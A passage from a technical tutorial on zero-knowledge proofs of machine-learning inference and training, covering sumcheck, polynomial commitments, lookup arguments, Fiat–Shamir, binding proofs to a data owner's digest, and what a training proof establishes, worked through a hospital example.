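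When two later layers use the same table, the auditor has two claims about it at different points. The auditor can multiply each claim by a random number, add the results, and have the server prove the combined claim. The chances of error add up over the rounds, but for ten thousand rounds with polynomials of degree 3, the total is only about 2⁻¹⁰⁹ in the larger field.

This backward order also saves memory. Solberg's prover goes through the model twice and recomputes values instead of storing them, so it never holds the witness for more than one layer at a time.

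### Polynomial commitments

At the end of the chain, the auditor needs the values of the extensions of the weights and inputs at random points. Computing these values would require reading billions of weights, which may be secret. A Merkle root alone doesn't help, because a membership proof verifies one entry of the committed table, and the value at a random point is not an entry.

A polynomial commitment is a short string that the server sends to fix its polynomial before it learns any challenges. The server can later give a short proof of the polynomial's value at any point. Because the commitment is binding, no efficient server can produce valid proofs of two different values at the same point.

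The KZG scheme, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, uses an elliptic curve. This is a set of points that one can add together. Multiplying a fixed point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is believed to be infeasible. A setup procedure picks a secret number τ and publishes the points for 1, τ, τ², and so on. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, describe how the server uses them:

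- To commit to f, it combines the published points into the point for f(τ).
- To open f at x, it reports y = f(x), divides f(X) − y by X − x, and sends the point for the quotient q(τ).
- The auditor checks that q(τ) × (τ − x) = f(τ) − y. An operation called a pairing lets it check one multiplication between hidden numbers.

For f(X) = 2X² + 24X + 70 at x = 4, the value is 198 and the quotient is 2X + 32. If τ were 10, both sides of the check would be 312. A false value would leave a remainder in the division, so the server would have no quotient to commit to. Anyone who knows τ can forge openings, so several parties generate it together, which is safe if at least one of them is honest.

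Hash-based commitments need no secret. The server treats the table as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at twice as many points as there are coefficients, and puts the results in a Merkle tree. The encodings of two different tables differ in more than half their positions, so even one changed entry is easy to detect by sampling.

To open the commitment, the server folds the table in half repeatedly. For C at (3, 5), it first uses the 5 to combine the two entries in each row:

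- (1 − 5) × 19 + 5 × 22 = 34
- (1 − 5) × 43 + 5 × 50 = 78

It then uses the 3 to combine the results into the value of the extension, (1 − 3) × 34 + 3 × 78 = 166. The server commits to the encoding of every folded table, and the auditor opens random positions to check that each table follows from the previous one. Solberg's auditor checks 153 random positions in every column of weights.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compared hash-based and elliptic-curve commitments on one block of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The hash-based proof was about seven times larger, at 6.56 MB against less than 1 MB. But the server made it in 9.3 seconds instead of about 14, and checking it took 2.4 seconds instead of about 6. The two versions used different fields, so the commitment may not explain the whole difference. Hash-based schemes should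 also remain secure against quantum computers, which would break elliptic-curve schemes.

Each opening reveals a little of the data. The value Ã(3, 4) = 11 is a linear equation in the two patients' four feature values, and four openings at suitable points would give the auditor all of them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *zkLoRA*, a system for proving the fine-tuning of language models, that plain sumcheck is not zero-knowledge for this reason. They use commitments that hide the polynomial's values. Solberg's proofs don't have this protection. About 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct every weight, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

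### Lookup arguments for ReLU and softmax

Some operations in a neural network are awkward to write with additions and multiplications. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A lookup argument instead uses a table of all permitted pairs of input and output. For ReLU on integer inputs from −2 to 2, the table is (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2). The server proves that every pair it used is in the table.

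To turn pairs into single numbers, the auditor picks a random β and replaces (u, v) with u + βv. With β = 10, the table becomes 99, 100, 0, 11 and 22 modulo 101. The false pair (−1, 1) becomes 9, which isn't in the table. The server also states how often each table value v occurs, m(v), and proves that

Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

at a random Z, where the aᵢ are the values it used. If it used (1, 1) twice and (−1, 0) once, both sides are 2/(Z − 11) + 1/(Z − 100). A false pair would add 1/(Z − 9) to the left side, with no matching term on the right. This method is called LogUp, and the server can prove the two sums by adding the fractions in pairs up a tree and running GKR on that tree.

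LogUp fails if there are too many lookups. Modulo 101, a server could use the false pair exactly 101 times, adding 101/(Z − 9), which is zero. A text of 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) takes about 700 billion lookups in Solberg's system, but the field has only about two billion elements. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts.

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to one. Language models use it to decide how much weight to give each earlier word. The server finds the highest score, subtracts each score from it, and looks up e^(−d) in a table for each difference d. Solberg's table stores these values as whole numbers up to 1,024. For the scores 3 and 1, a table at this scale gives 1,024 and 139. Dividing each by their total, 1,163, with the help of another table, gives about 0.88 and 0.12.

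These tables are part of the model's definition. If the server supplied them, it could change what the model computes and still produce valid proofs. Solberg's auditor therefore takes a digest of the tables from a public registry.

### Removing the interaction

The protocol is secure only if the server commits to its answer before it sees the challenges. If the server had known the auditor would choose (3, 5), it could have changed the 50 to 51 and the 19 to 55. The extension of this false table at (3, 5) is 469, which is again 65 modulo 101. The server could then have sent the true g, and every later check would have succeeded.

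A live auditor can easily enforce this order but has to be online, and nobody else can rely on the exchange. A regulator who later reads the messages can't tell whether the auditor chose the challenges at random or agreed on them with the server. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces each challenge with a hash of everything the server has sent so far. Because each challenge depends on the messages before it, the server can't choose those messages to suit the challenge, and anyone can recompute the hashes. The proof becomes a file that the hospital, the regulator or a patient can check years later.

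The hash has to cover the statement as well as the messages. If it left out C, the server could compute the challenge (3, 5) first and then choose the false table above.

A server that works alone can also make as many attempts as it likes. With a 3.9% chance of success per attempt, it would need about 26 tries on average, so a field of 101 elements offers no protection. In Solberg's analysis, the chance of success is at most 2⁻¹⁰³ times the number of hashes the server computes, so even 2⁶⁰ hashes would give a cheating server a chance of at most 2⁻⁴³. The 2⁻¹⁰³ figure takes into account a puzzle that multiplies the computation needed for each attempt by about 2³⁰.

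### The main families of proof systems

Researchers usually distinguish four families of proof systems, although the families overlap. Xia and colleagues point out that designers can choose the interactive part of a proof and its commitment scheme largely independently. Solberg's system, for example, combines sumcheck with hash-based commitments.

Sumcheck-based systems follow the structure of the network. They prove a matrix product as a whole, without a separate equation for each multiplication. Most provers for large models use this approach, although it requires designing a protocol for each type of layer.

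Circuit-based SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge) expand the whole computation into equations of one fixed form. They work for any computation, and their proofs can be very small. In the simplest version, however, every multiplication needs its own equation, so multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about a billion equations. Chen and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose system could take hundreds of hours to prove one run of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Their own system, ZKTorch, is a compromise that translates 61 common types of layer into a smaller set of building blocks, proves each block with a specialised protocol, and merges these proofs into one.

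Hash-based proofs, such as STARKs (scalable transparent arguments of knowledge), use error-correcting codes and Merkle trees. They need no secret setup and can use small fields that suit ordinary hardware, but their proofs are larger. Xia and colleagues found no public prover of this type that could handle a whole language model. Solberg's system can now handle one, as can FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

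A zero-knowledge virtual machine proves that a simple processor ran a given program correctly, one instruction after another. The hospital's programmers could write their training code in an ordinary language without designing any equations. But each step of a matrix product becomes several instructions to load, multiply, add and store numbers, and the machine has to prove all of them. It therefore cannot use the shortcut that sumcheck offers for matrices. Some newer designs, such as Jolt, reduce this work by looking up the results of instructions in structured tables.

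### What a proof of inference establishes

Inference means running a finished model on an input. A proof of inference typically shows that a model with committed weights, given a certain prompt, produces a certain output. It does not show that the output is true or useful.

zkLLM, from 2024, was an early system for large models. It uses sumcheck for matrix products, a lookup argument for the other operations, and a separate protocol for attention, the part of the model that contains the softmax. According to Xia and colleagues, it takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, and the proof is smaller than 200 kB. When they ran a reworked version of its public code on a slower card, even a model with seven billion weights needed an estimated 25 minutes.

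*DiFR* (2025), a paper on cheaper ways to check inference, repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days of proving for an answer of 2,000 tokens. The estimate is based on a separate proof for every token. Because each token depends only on the ones before it, a server can instead wait until the answer is finished, run the whole text through the model in one pass, and prove that each token was the right choice at its position. The estimate also adds 23 days for committing to the weights, but the server only has to do that once per model, which takes 986 seconds.

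DeepProve, a 2026 system, proves whole answers in this way. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, improves on zkLLM by removing the interaction it required. Both groups tested their systems on small models.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 s for one inference | Xia and colleagues |
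| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | 2,646 s per token | *DiFR* |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 86 tokens per minute | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 111 tokens per second | Solberg |

The figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and different lengths of text, and some of the systems prove less than others. FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, and the speed applies to batches of 24 texts. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework meant to support an even larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

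In Solberg's system, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and are much smaller, at about 18.8 MB per request.

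Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the result can depend on the order of additions and on how many requests the server processes together. The whole-number version gives the same result every time, but it is a slightly different model. For Qwen2.5-32B, its most likely next token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by less than two percentage points. A provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve customers the whole-number version, because a proof about that version doesn't cover answers from the original.

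### The proof covers only what the statement names

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the goal as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. How much this means to a customer depends on the details of the statement. Solberg's statement names the committed weights, the prompt, the full answer, the rules for choosing tokens and for stopping, and a random number from the customer. Each of these closes a loophole:

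- Without the full prompt, the server could put hidden instructions in front of the customer's question.
- Without the stopping rule, it could cut the answer short, because the beginning of a valid answer would also be valid.
- Without the customer's random number, it could try many random choices and send the answer it liked best.

FlashProve leaves some of these open. By default, each proof covers a single token. FlashProve does not check random choices, and it accepts a shortened reply as complete.

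A software bug can also leave an input out. In the reworked zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues tested, nothing tied the weights' values to the claim, so they could change the weights alone and the proof still verified.

A correct commitment to the weights doesn't show that the weights are good. Xia and colleagues point to an attack by Gong, Liu and Li (2026) in which a provider keeps the declared architecture and number of weights, but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is valid because the provider ran the model it committed to. The attack fails if the customer knows the digest of a trusted public model and compares it with the digest in the statement.

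A sound proof does not by itself show that the server used the hospital's records. Suppose the server fills matrix A with the two invented patients from the forged training step, whose features are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and commits to this false matrix itself. Multiplying it by B gives the predictions 12 and 14 for the first invented patient and 24 and 28 for the second. The sumcheck succeeds and the openings match the commitment, so the auditor accepts. The proof shows only that the server correctly multiplied the matrix it committed to by B. To tie the predictions to the hospital's patients, the statement must also contain the hospital's own digest, and the proof must show that the matrix came from the records behind that digest.

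## Tying the proof to the data owner's digest

When the statement includes the hospital's digest, the server must prove that it knows records matching that digest and that running the stated computation on those same records gives the stated output. Two separate proofs would not be enough, since the server could use the real records in one and invented ones in the other. The auditor also has to get the digest from the hospital, not from the server's proof file.

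The server can tie the computation to the digest by recomputing the hospital's hash inside the proof. It can also prove a link to a special kind of hash that the hospital computed beforehand, or open a polynomial commitment that the hospital made.

### Recomputing the hash inside the proof

Pantry, a 2013 system, was the first to prove computations on stored data in this way. Braun, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Verifying computations with state* that earlier systems required the client to handle all the input, which doesn't help a client whose data is stored on someone else's server. Pantry names each block of data by its hash. A program calls GetBlock with a name to receive the block, and PutBlock with a block to store it and receive its name.

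Suppose the hospital keeps only the hash of its first record, which has features (1, 2) and label 2. As a toy hash, take s³ modulo 101, where s = first feature + 10 × second feature + 7 × label. Here s is 35 and the hash is 51. A program that fetches this record and makes a prediction with weights (1, 1) works as follows:

1. The program requests the block named 51.
2. The server looks up the name in an ordinary database and finds (1, 2, 2). The proof does not cover this lookup.
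3. The server puts the three numbers into the witness as x₁, x₂ and y.
4. The equations s = x₁ + 10x₂ + 7y, t = s × s and 51 = t × s check that the block has the right name.
5. The equation p = x₁ + x₂ gives the prediction, 3.

The hash and the prediction use the same variables, x₁ and x₂. If the server substitutes an invented patient with features (1, 1) and label 2, the hash becomes 71 and the equations fail. The toy hash is too small to be secure, since a patient with features (5, 3) and label 0 also hashes to 51. With a collision-resistant hash, the server could not find another patient with the same hash.

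Pantry uses Merkle trees for larger collections, and the server also puts the sibling hashes into the witness. Reading one 64-bit number from a tree of 2²⁰ numbers takes 93,000 equations. Reading a 1 KB block by its own name takes 13,000, although the block holds 128 such numbers. A training program should therefore fetch its data in large blocks.

One of Pantry's test programs resembles the hospital's case. A server holds 1,024 patient records and fits a linear model to them for an analyst who doesn't see them. Fitting the model took 30 microseconds, and proving it took 9.1 minutes, about 18 million times as long. The analyst's computer needed 7.7 minutes to set up the program once, and then 6.2 milliseconds to check each proof. Of the roughly 700,000 equations, 400,000 dealt with storage, 250,000 dealt with a commitment that hid the records, and very few concerned the regression itself.

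Pantry does not guarantee that the server keeps the data. A server could delete the hospital's records, and nobody would notice until a later program requested them. The server would then fail to produce a proof, but the hospital could not tell whether the server had lost the records, was refusing to cooperate, or had received a mistyped digest.

### The cost of hashing a large dataset

Suppose a larger hospital has 2²⁰ records of 1 KB each, about 1 GB in total, and publishes a SHA-256 Merkle root. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte chunks, running a compression function on each. A 1 KB record fills 16 chunks, and the padding at the end needs a 17th. Hashing a pair of hashes takes two compressions. The whole tree therefore takes

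17 × 2²⁰ + 2 × (2²⁰ − 1) ≈ 19.9 million compressions.

One compression takes 25,840 equations, according to a test in library code on Docs.rs, so the tree needs about 5.1 × 10¹¹ equations. If the server proved a separate path to the root for every record, it would need three times as many, because the paths share most of their upper hashes and the server would have to prove those hashes repeatedly.

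SHA-256 mixes individual bits, which ordinary chips do quickly, but a proof over a large field needs a separate equation for almost every bit operation. *Hash First, Argue Later* (Fiore, Fournet and colleagues, 2016) measured speeds on one processor core at which hashing the 1 GB would take about seven seconds, and proving the hashes with the paper's SHA-256 setup would take about 70 years. Newer provers are much faster and can divide the work among many machines, but proving the hashes can still take more work than proving the computation they protect.

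Proof-friendly hashes need far fewer equations because they use additions and multiplications in the proof's own field. Poseidon, a common choice, repeatedly raises numbers to a power and mixes them with a matrix. *Poseidon, by hand and by code*, by Dax the Dev, gives about 250 equations for hashing a short text with Poseidon, compared with about 24,000 for SHA-256. These figures come from a developer's blog, so they are only a rough guide. If 250 equations are enough to hash two field elements, a 1 KB record, which fits into 34 elements, takes about 8,000.

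Pantry used Ajtai's hash, which multiplies the input bits by a large matrix. The table compares the three hashes, with estimated totals for Ajtai and Poseidon.

| Hash | Equations per 1 KB record | Equations for the whole tree | Source of the basic count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 439,000 | 5.1 × 10¹¹ | Docs.rs |
| Ajtai | 13,000 | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | Braun and colleagues |
| Poseidon | about 8,000 | about 9 × 10⁹ | Dax the Dev |

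Poseidon could do better still. RareSkills, a programming tutorial site, reports that the number of equations barely rises when Poseidon takes more elements at once. According to the same site, cryptographers understand Poseidon's security less well than that of SHA-256. Poseidon is also slower on ordinary computers, so the hospital would need more time to compute the digest. The hospital has to choose Poseidon before publishing the digest, because it does not help a server that must match an existing SHA-256 root.

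### Hashing first and choosing the computation later

Fiore and colleagues keep the hash out of the proved computation altogether. In many proof systems, the auditor already combines the inputs x₁, x₂, … into one elliptic-curve point,

c = x₁F₁ + x₂F₂ + …

The points Fᵢ belong to one particular program, so c cannot serve as a general digest. The paper therefore adds a second set of points, Hᵢ, that does not depend on any program. The hospital computes

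σ = x₁H₁ + x₂H₂ + …

once and uses σ as its digest. Whenever someone chooses a program to run on the data, the server computes c for that program and proves that c and σ contain the same numbers.

In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the auditor picks two secret numbers, δ and k, and gives the server the points Tᵢ = δFᵢ + kHᵢ. The server returns Φ = x₁T₁ + x₂T₂ + …, and the auditor checks that Φ = δc + kσ. For features (1, 2), both sides equal T₁ + 2T₂. If the server instead used (1, 1) in the computation, c would be F₁ + F₂, and the server would have to send T₁ + T₂ + kH₂ to pass the check. It has T₂ = δF₂ + kH₂ but cannot separate the two terms. The other version uses pairings instead of secrets, so anyone can check the link.

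The server takes half a second to handle 1,000 input words of 254 bits this way, compared with 10 minutes using Ajtai's hash inside the proof and 18 hours using SHA-256. The time saved on a complete program depends on how much of the work was hashing. In the paper's tests, proving a search through 60,000 letters of DNA took 710 seconds instead of 1,695 with Ajtai's hash. Proving a statistical calculation on 1,024 numbers took 2,085 seconds instead of 2,100, because almost all the work was in the calculation.

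The hospital has to do more work to compute its digest, since every word of data needs a multiplication on the curve. For the 1 GB dataset, this would take a little over two hours on one core. The hospital can instead let the server compute σ and then check it. To do this, the hospital hashes the records together with σ to get a number α, and computes x₁ + x₂α + x₃α² + …. The server has to prove that the numbers inside σ give the same result. With α = 3, the record (1, 2, 2) gives 25, but the false record (1, 1, 2) gives 22. Because α depends on σ, the server can't choose σ to suit α. The hospital's part of this check would take about 20 seconds for the 1 GB dataset.

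The digest is also easy to update. If the hospital corrects the second patient's label, the sixth number in its data, from 8 to 7, it subtracts H₆ from σ. Several hospitals can hash their own records separately, using different points, and add the results to get a digest of the pooled dataset.

### A polynomial commitment as the digest

Sumcheck already ends with a claim about the value of the data table at a random point. If the hospital committed to that table with a polynomial commitment, opening the commitment at this point ties the computation to the hospital's records. The proof then doesn't need to recompute a hash or link two digests.

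The features of the hospital's first two patients have the extension 1 + 2x + k, which equals 11 at (3, 4). The features of the invented patients, (1, 1) and (2, 2), have the extension 1 + x, which equals 4 at the same point. A server that computed with the invented patients would need to open the hospital's commitment to 4, but that commitment opens only to 11.

The same commitment lets an auditor check a single record, because each entry of the table is the extension's value at that entry's address. Unlike the RSA accumulator and the set-based digests for model publishers, it also fixes the order of the records and how often each one occurs. But it provides no easy way to prove that a record is absent, so a publisher that has to prove this would also need a sorted tree.

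This is the most convenient option for a hospital that has not yet published a digest, but the hospital must decide early which proof system the server will use. Computing a KZG commitment takes the hospital roughly one curve multiplication per value. A hash-based commitment avoids these multiplications, but its Merkle root differs from the root of an ordinary tree over the records because its leaves hold an encoded version of the table.

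### Binding the data once for many epochs

Over ten epochs, the small hospital's server reads each of the eight records ten times, but it only has to bind each record to the digest once. If one large proof covers the whole run, the server checks the hashes once, and every training step refers to the same variables.

Servers usually split a long run into many proofs, and variables do not carry over from one proof to the next. If the server called GetBlock again for every record it read, it would repeat the hashing in each epoch. For the 1 GB dataset, ten epochs would take more than 5 × 10¹² equations for SHA-256 alone. The server can avoid this by making a polynomial commitment to the table and proving once that the commitment matches the hospital's digest. It then opens the commitment at each step, which takes some work but no rehashing of the records. If the hospital corrects a record and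 issues a new digest, the server has to prove the match again.

### When the owner and the server use different commitments

Suppose the hospital published an ordinary Merkle root in March, and the server will now train with a polynomial commitment. If the server committed to invented patients, membership proofs against the root would not reveal it. The auditor needs proof that the root and the polynomial commitment represent the same table.

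The general solution is to rebuild the Merkle tree inside a proof, with the committed table as its input. For the 1 GB dataset, this takes the 5.1 × 10¹¹ equations calculated above, but it only has to be done once.

A hospital that still has its records can do this with much less computation. After the server has sent its commitment, the hospital picks a random point, evaluates the extension of its own table there, and asks the server to open the commitment at that point. In the example above, the hospital would expect 11, and a server that had committed to the table with the invented patients could only show 4. If the values match, the hospital signs the commitment as a second digest of the March records. An auditor without the records has to trust this signature or insist on the full proof.

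The tables may legitimately differ because the server rescaled the features or removed incomplete records before training. The proof then has to cover this preparation too. Pantry does this by using digests to name intermediate data, so the output digest of one proved program becomes the input digest of the next.

### A training proof joined to a bank's records

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank doesn't want to give the records to an auditor as evidence, so it publishes a commitment to them. The company publishes a commitment to its training set before training. The auditor then checks that the company trained a linear or logistic regression correctly on the committed set, and learns which training records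 also appear in the bank's records.

The company commits to each column of its table, such as the labels, and uses these commitments for the sumchecks in every training step. It also makes a KZG commitment to each record. The bank makes KZG commitments to its own records and stores them as keys in a tree designed by Micali, Rabin and Kilian. The tree allows proofs that a key is present or absent without revealing any other keys. Identical records give identical keys, so the bank can look up each of the company's records and send the auditor a proof of whether it is in the tree.

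With 256 records and 23 features, one training step takes about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check. In tests with 4,096 records, of which between 5% and 100% came from the bank, the auditor classified every record correctly. The tests included no forged proofs, so they show only that the system works when everyone follows the protocol.

Sharma found and fixed a soundness error in the check for linear regression. In each step, the company commits to a list of errors (prediction minus label) and proves that it calculated the gradient from those errors and the features. But the auditor originally didn't check the errors against the labels. For the hospital's first two patients and weights (1, 1), the true errors are +1 and −1. A dishonest company could have committed to the errors 0 and 0, validly proved that the resulting gradient was zero, and returned the starting weights as a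 trained model. It could also have trained on any other labels.

The fix compares the errors with the data at a random point r. For these two patients, the extensions are:

- first feature: 1 + 2r
- second feature: 2 + 2r
- label: 2 + 6r
- error: 1 − 2r

At r = 5, the features give 11 and 12 and the label gives 32, so the error should be 11 + 12 − 32 = −9. The true errors give −9, but the false ones give 0. The check needs only a few more openings of existing commitments.

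The thesis may contain another error of the same kind. The company also commits to a list that marks each record with 1 if it is in the current batch and 0 if it is not, but the printed verification procedure does not check that these numbers are 0 or 1. Without this check, a company could give records any weights, even negative ones, and steer the model almost anywhere.

The thesis has a larger gap, which Sharma acknowledges. Nothing proves that the column commitments and the record commitments describe the same table, so the company could train on stolen records and show the auditor record commitments for harmless ones. Sharma assumes that this does not happen, and says the most important future work is a proof that opens both kinds of commitment at a shared random position.

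A check of this kind looks feasible, because KZG commitments can be added together. At r = 5, the auditor multiplies the first record's commitment by 1 − 5 = −4 and the second's by 5, and adds the results. This gives a commitment to

−4 × (1, 2, 2) + 5 × (3, 4, 8) = (11, 12, 32),

and these are exactly the values that the three columns should have at r = 5. If the columns came from other patients, at least one value would almost certainly differ. For 2²⁰ records, the additions would take the auditor about four minutes at the speeds that Fiore and colleagues measured.

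Exact matching is harder to fix. Changing one digit in each stolen record hides the overlap, as with proofs of absence from a sorted tree. The record commitments also contain no randomness, so anyone can guess a record and test the guess. The thesis suggests adding randomness, but then the bank and the company would get different keys for the same record unless they shared the random numbers.

For the hospital, exact matching is an advantage. If the auditor requires every training record to be in the hospital's tree, the server can't add invented records or alter real ones, though it could still leave some real ones out.

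### How long the binding lasts

A commitment is binding only while the underlying mathematical problem remains hard, but a dispute over training data may arise decades after the commitment was made. With a large enough quantum computer, someone could use Shor's algorithm to recover the secret number τ from the points that a KZG setup publishes, and then open an old commitment to any value. They could use the same algorithm to find a second dataset with the same digest σ in the scheme by Fiore and colleagues, and to forge proofs for the bank's tree.

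Hash-based commitments do not fail in this way. In theory, the best known quantum methods reduce the work of finding a SHA-256 collision from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵, but they need an enormous quantum memory. The security of Ajtai's hash depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Shor's algorithm does not solve these problems, but estimates of their difficulty can change as attacks improve.

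Attackers can also break a hash without quantum computers. Fiore and colleagues still included SHA-1 in their performance comparison in 2016, and other researchers published the first SHA-1 collision a year later. Researchers have had less time to find such weaknesses in the newer proof-friendly hashes.

If an auditor checked a proof before the break and recorded the date, the proof is still good evidence, because the server could not have forged it at the time. A proof that first appears after the break provides no evidence, even if it refers to a much older digest. A commitment can keep its data secret even after it stops being binding. A quantum computer could forge openings of Pedersen commitments, the elliptic-curve type in the bank's tree, but it could not read the original data from the commitments alone, because they hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power.

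The hospital can prepare for a break in the elliptic curve's security by publishing a SHA-256 root alongside its polynomial commitment, which takes a few seconds of hashing. After a break, the root would still fix the records, and the server could prove the training again with a hash-based system. The hospital has to publish the root with a trustworthy date from the start, because after the break nobody could use the old commitment to confirm that the root covers the same records.

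## What it means to have trained on the committed data

Once the hospital's digest is part of the statement, "the server trained this model on the hospital's records" becomes a mathematical claim. Let D be the records, s the random numbers used in training, and M the final weights. The server proves that it knows D, s, M and three random strings r for which

- c_D = Com(D; r_D)
- c_S = Com(s; r_S)
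- c_M = Com(M; r_M)
- M = Train(D, s)

Here Com(D; r_D) is a commitment to D made with the random string r_D, and c_D is the hospital's digest. The auditor sees the three commitments and a public description of the algorithm Train. Papers on proofs of training use this formal relation with small differences. Garg and colleagues put the data and the randomness into one commitment, and *ZKBoost* leaves out the randomness.

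The two papers also define soundness differently. Garg and colleagues require only that no efficient server can get a different model accepted after an honest commitment, while *ZKBoost* requires knowledge soundness.

The last equation makes sense only if Train always gives the same result for the same inputs. Ordinary floating-point training does not, for the same reasons that ordinary inference does not, so *ZKBoost* proves a version that stores every number with a fixed precision. This version's accuracy stays within 1% of the original's. For the hospital's model, the description of Train would have to include a rule for rounding the weights.

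The equation specifies the result of training but not how the server obtained it. *ZKBoost* checks the finished decision trees from the leaves upward instead of rerunning the training inside the proof, and the paper proves that this check succeeds exactly when the training algorithm would produce those trees. A server that bought the model from someone else could pass the check if it also knew the records. This doesn't harm the hospital, because the weights are the same either way.

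### Four claims in one sentence

In ordinary speech, "trained on these records" covers four claims, and a dishonest server can satisfy some of them without the others.

| Claim | What the server could do if the statement left it open | What the statement must fix |
|---|---|---|
| Every record the server read came from the set | Mix in another customer's patients | The hospital's digest, with every record in every batch tied to it |
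| The server read every record | Train on records 1 and 2 for all forty steps | The batch schedule |
| Nothing else influenced the model | Start from weights trained elsewhere, or pick a convenient seed | The starting weights, the seed and every other constant |
| The server followed the stated algorithm | Stop after twenty steps, or change the learning rate | The program, including its rounding rules and number of steps |

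All four follow from M = Train(D, s) if the description of Train specifies everything in the right-hand column. But a designer can easily write a weaker statement by accident. If the statement requires only that *some* sequence of forty batches from D leads to M, the server can choose the batches. It could use the first two patients for all forty batches, and every membership check would succeed.

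The usual solution is to compute the schedule from a seed, a short random number that a public generator expands into all the random numbers training needs. Train uses the seed to shuffle the eight records before each epoch, then takes them two at a time. The server has to prove that it read each record once per epoch. One way is for the auditor to pick a random z and the server to show that the product of (z − record number) over the eight records it read equals (z − 1)(z − 2)…(z − 8). For z = 10, this product is 88 modulo 101. If the server read record 1 twice and skipped record 8, it would get 93 instead. Garg and colleagues use a stronger check of this kind that also verifies that the records follow one particular order.

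The order of the data can greatly change the trained model. Suppose the server trains on the first two patients one at a time, starting from weights (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1. Before training, the mean squared error on the two patients is 1. If the server reads patient 2 first, it ends with weights (1.09, 0.98) and an error of 0.88. If it reads patient 1 first, it ends with weights (1.53, 1.64) and an error of 8.91. Thudi and colleagues describe an attack by Shumailov and colleagues that exploits this effect in neural networks. By choosing only the order of clean data, an attacker can stop a network from learning or teach it behaviour that is not in the data.

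### Trying many seeds

Even when the statement is complete, the auditor may draw a false conclusion from a valid proof. The server can produce such a proof in each of the following cases.

If the server picks the seed, its operator can train many times and keep the model they like best. Suppose one seed in a hundred gives a model that overestimates the stays of well-insured patients. An operator who tries 300 seeds has a 95% chance of finding at least one such model. They can then prove that every step of the chosen run was correct without revealing the other 299 runs. The operator selected the model by preference, so the claim that nothing else influenced it is false.

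A server that supplies the random numbers directly can do more than one that supplies a seed. In the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the tampered random numbers look genuine to every efficient observer, so publishing them after training would not reveal the tampering. Expanding a short seed with a public generator should stop this attack, because the server would have to find a seed that produces the tampered numbers, but the server could still try 300 seeds.

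Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The auditor can supply the randomness, the server can prove that it sampled the randomness correctly, or several servers can generate it together, which works if at least one of them is honest. The auditor's own seed is the simplest choice for the hospital, and Garg and colleagues note that their protocol can use one directly. If neither side trusts the other, they can flip coins by commitment. In an example with a much shorter seed than a real one, the server commits to 5, the hospital announces 9, and the server opens its commitment. The seed is the sum modulo 16, which is 14. Neither side could steer the sum, because each chose its number without seeing the other's.

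The auditor should reveal the seed only after receiving the digest. Otherwise, a developer who owns the data could try different versions of the dataset, leaving out one patient or another, until it got a model it liked. The auditor should also record abandoned runs, because a server that may ask for a new seed after every supposed crash can choose among many models too.

### Starting weights trained on other data

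Suppose the server has trained a model on another hospital's patients and ended with weights (4, −1). It uses these as the starting weights for the first hospital's job. They correctly predict 2 days for the first patient and 8 for the second, so both errors are zero and the training step leaves the weights unchanged. The proof of this step is valid, but the model comes entirely from the other hospital's data.

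Publishing the starting weights, as the protocol of Garg and colleagues does, lets the auditor see that training began at (4, −1) but not where those numbers came from. The description of Train should therefore set the starting weights to fixed values such as zero, or compute them from the auditor's seed.

In fine-tuning, the developer starts from a model trained on other data. The proven statement should therefore include the base model's digest, and the accurate claim is "fine-tuned from this base model on these records". The auditor needs separate evidence about the data used to train the base model.

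Other data can also influence the trained model through its input features. Garg and colleagues consider a developer who runs its records through a large existing model and trains a small model on the outputs. The large model's operator could sign the developer's commitment to confirm that the committed features are outputs of that model. Alternatively, the operator could sign each set of features, and the developer would prove that it knows valid signatures on everything it committed to. The signatures identify the large model but do not show what its operator trained it on.

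### Late and invented datasets

The formal relation doesn't require the developer to commit to the data before training. A developer could train on the hospital's first two patients without permission and get the weights (1.1, 1.1). It could then look for other data that lead to the same weights, such as the two invented patients from the forged training step. If it commits to the invented patients and proves the training step on them, every equation in the relation holds.

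The order of events can prevent this. The developer first posts the dataset's digest on a dated public record, then the auditor supplies the seed, and training starts only after that. A developer that already had a finished model would have to commit to a dataset that leads to that model before knowing the starting weights or the order of the records.

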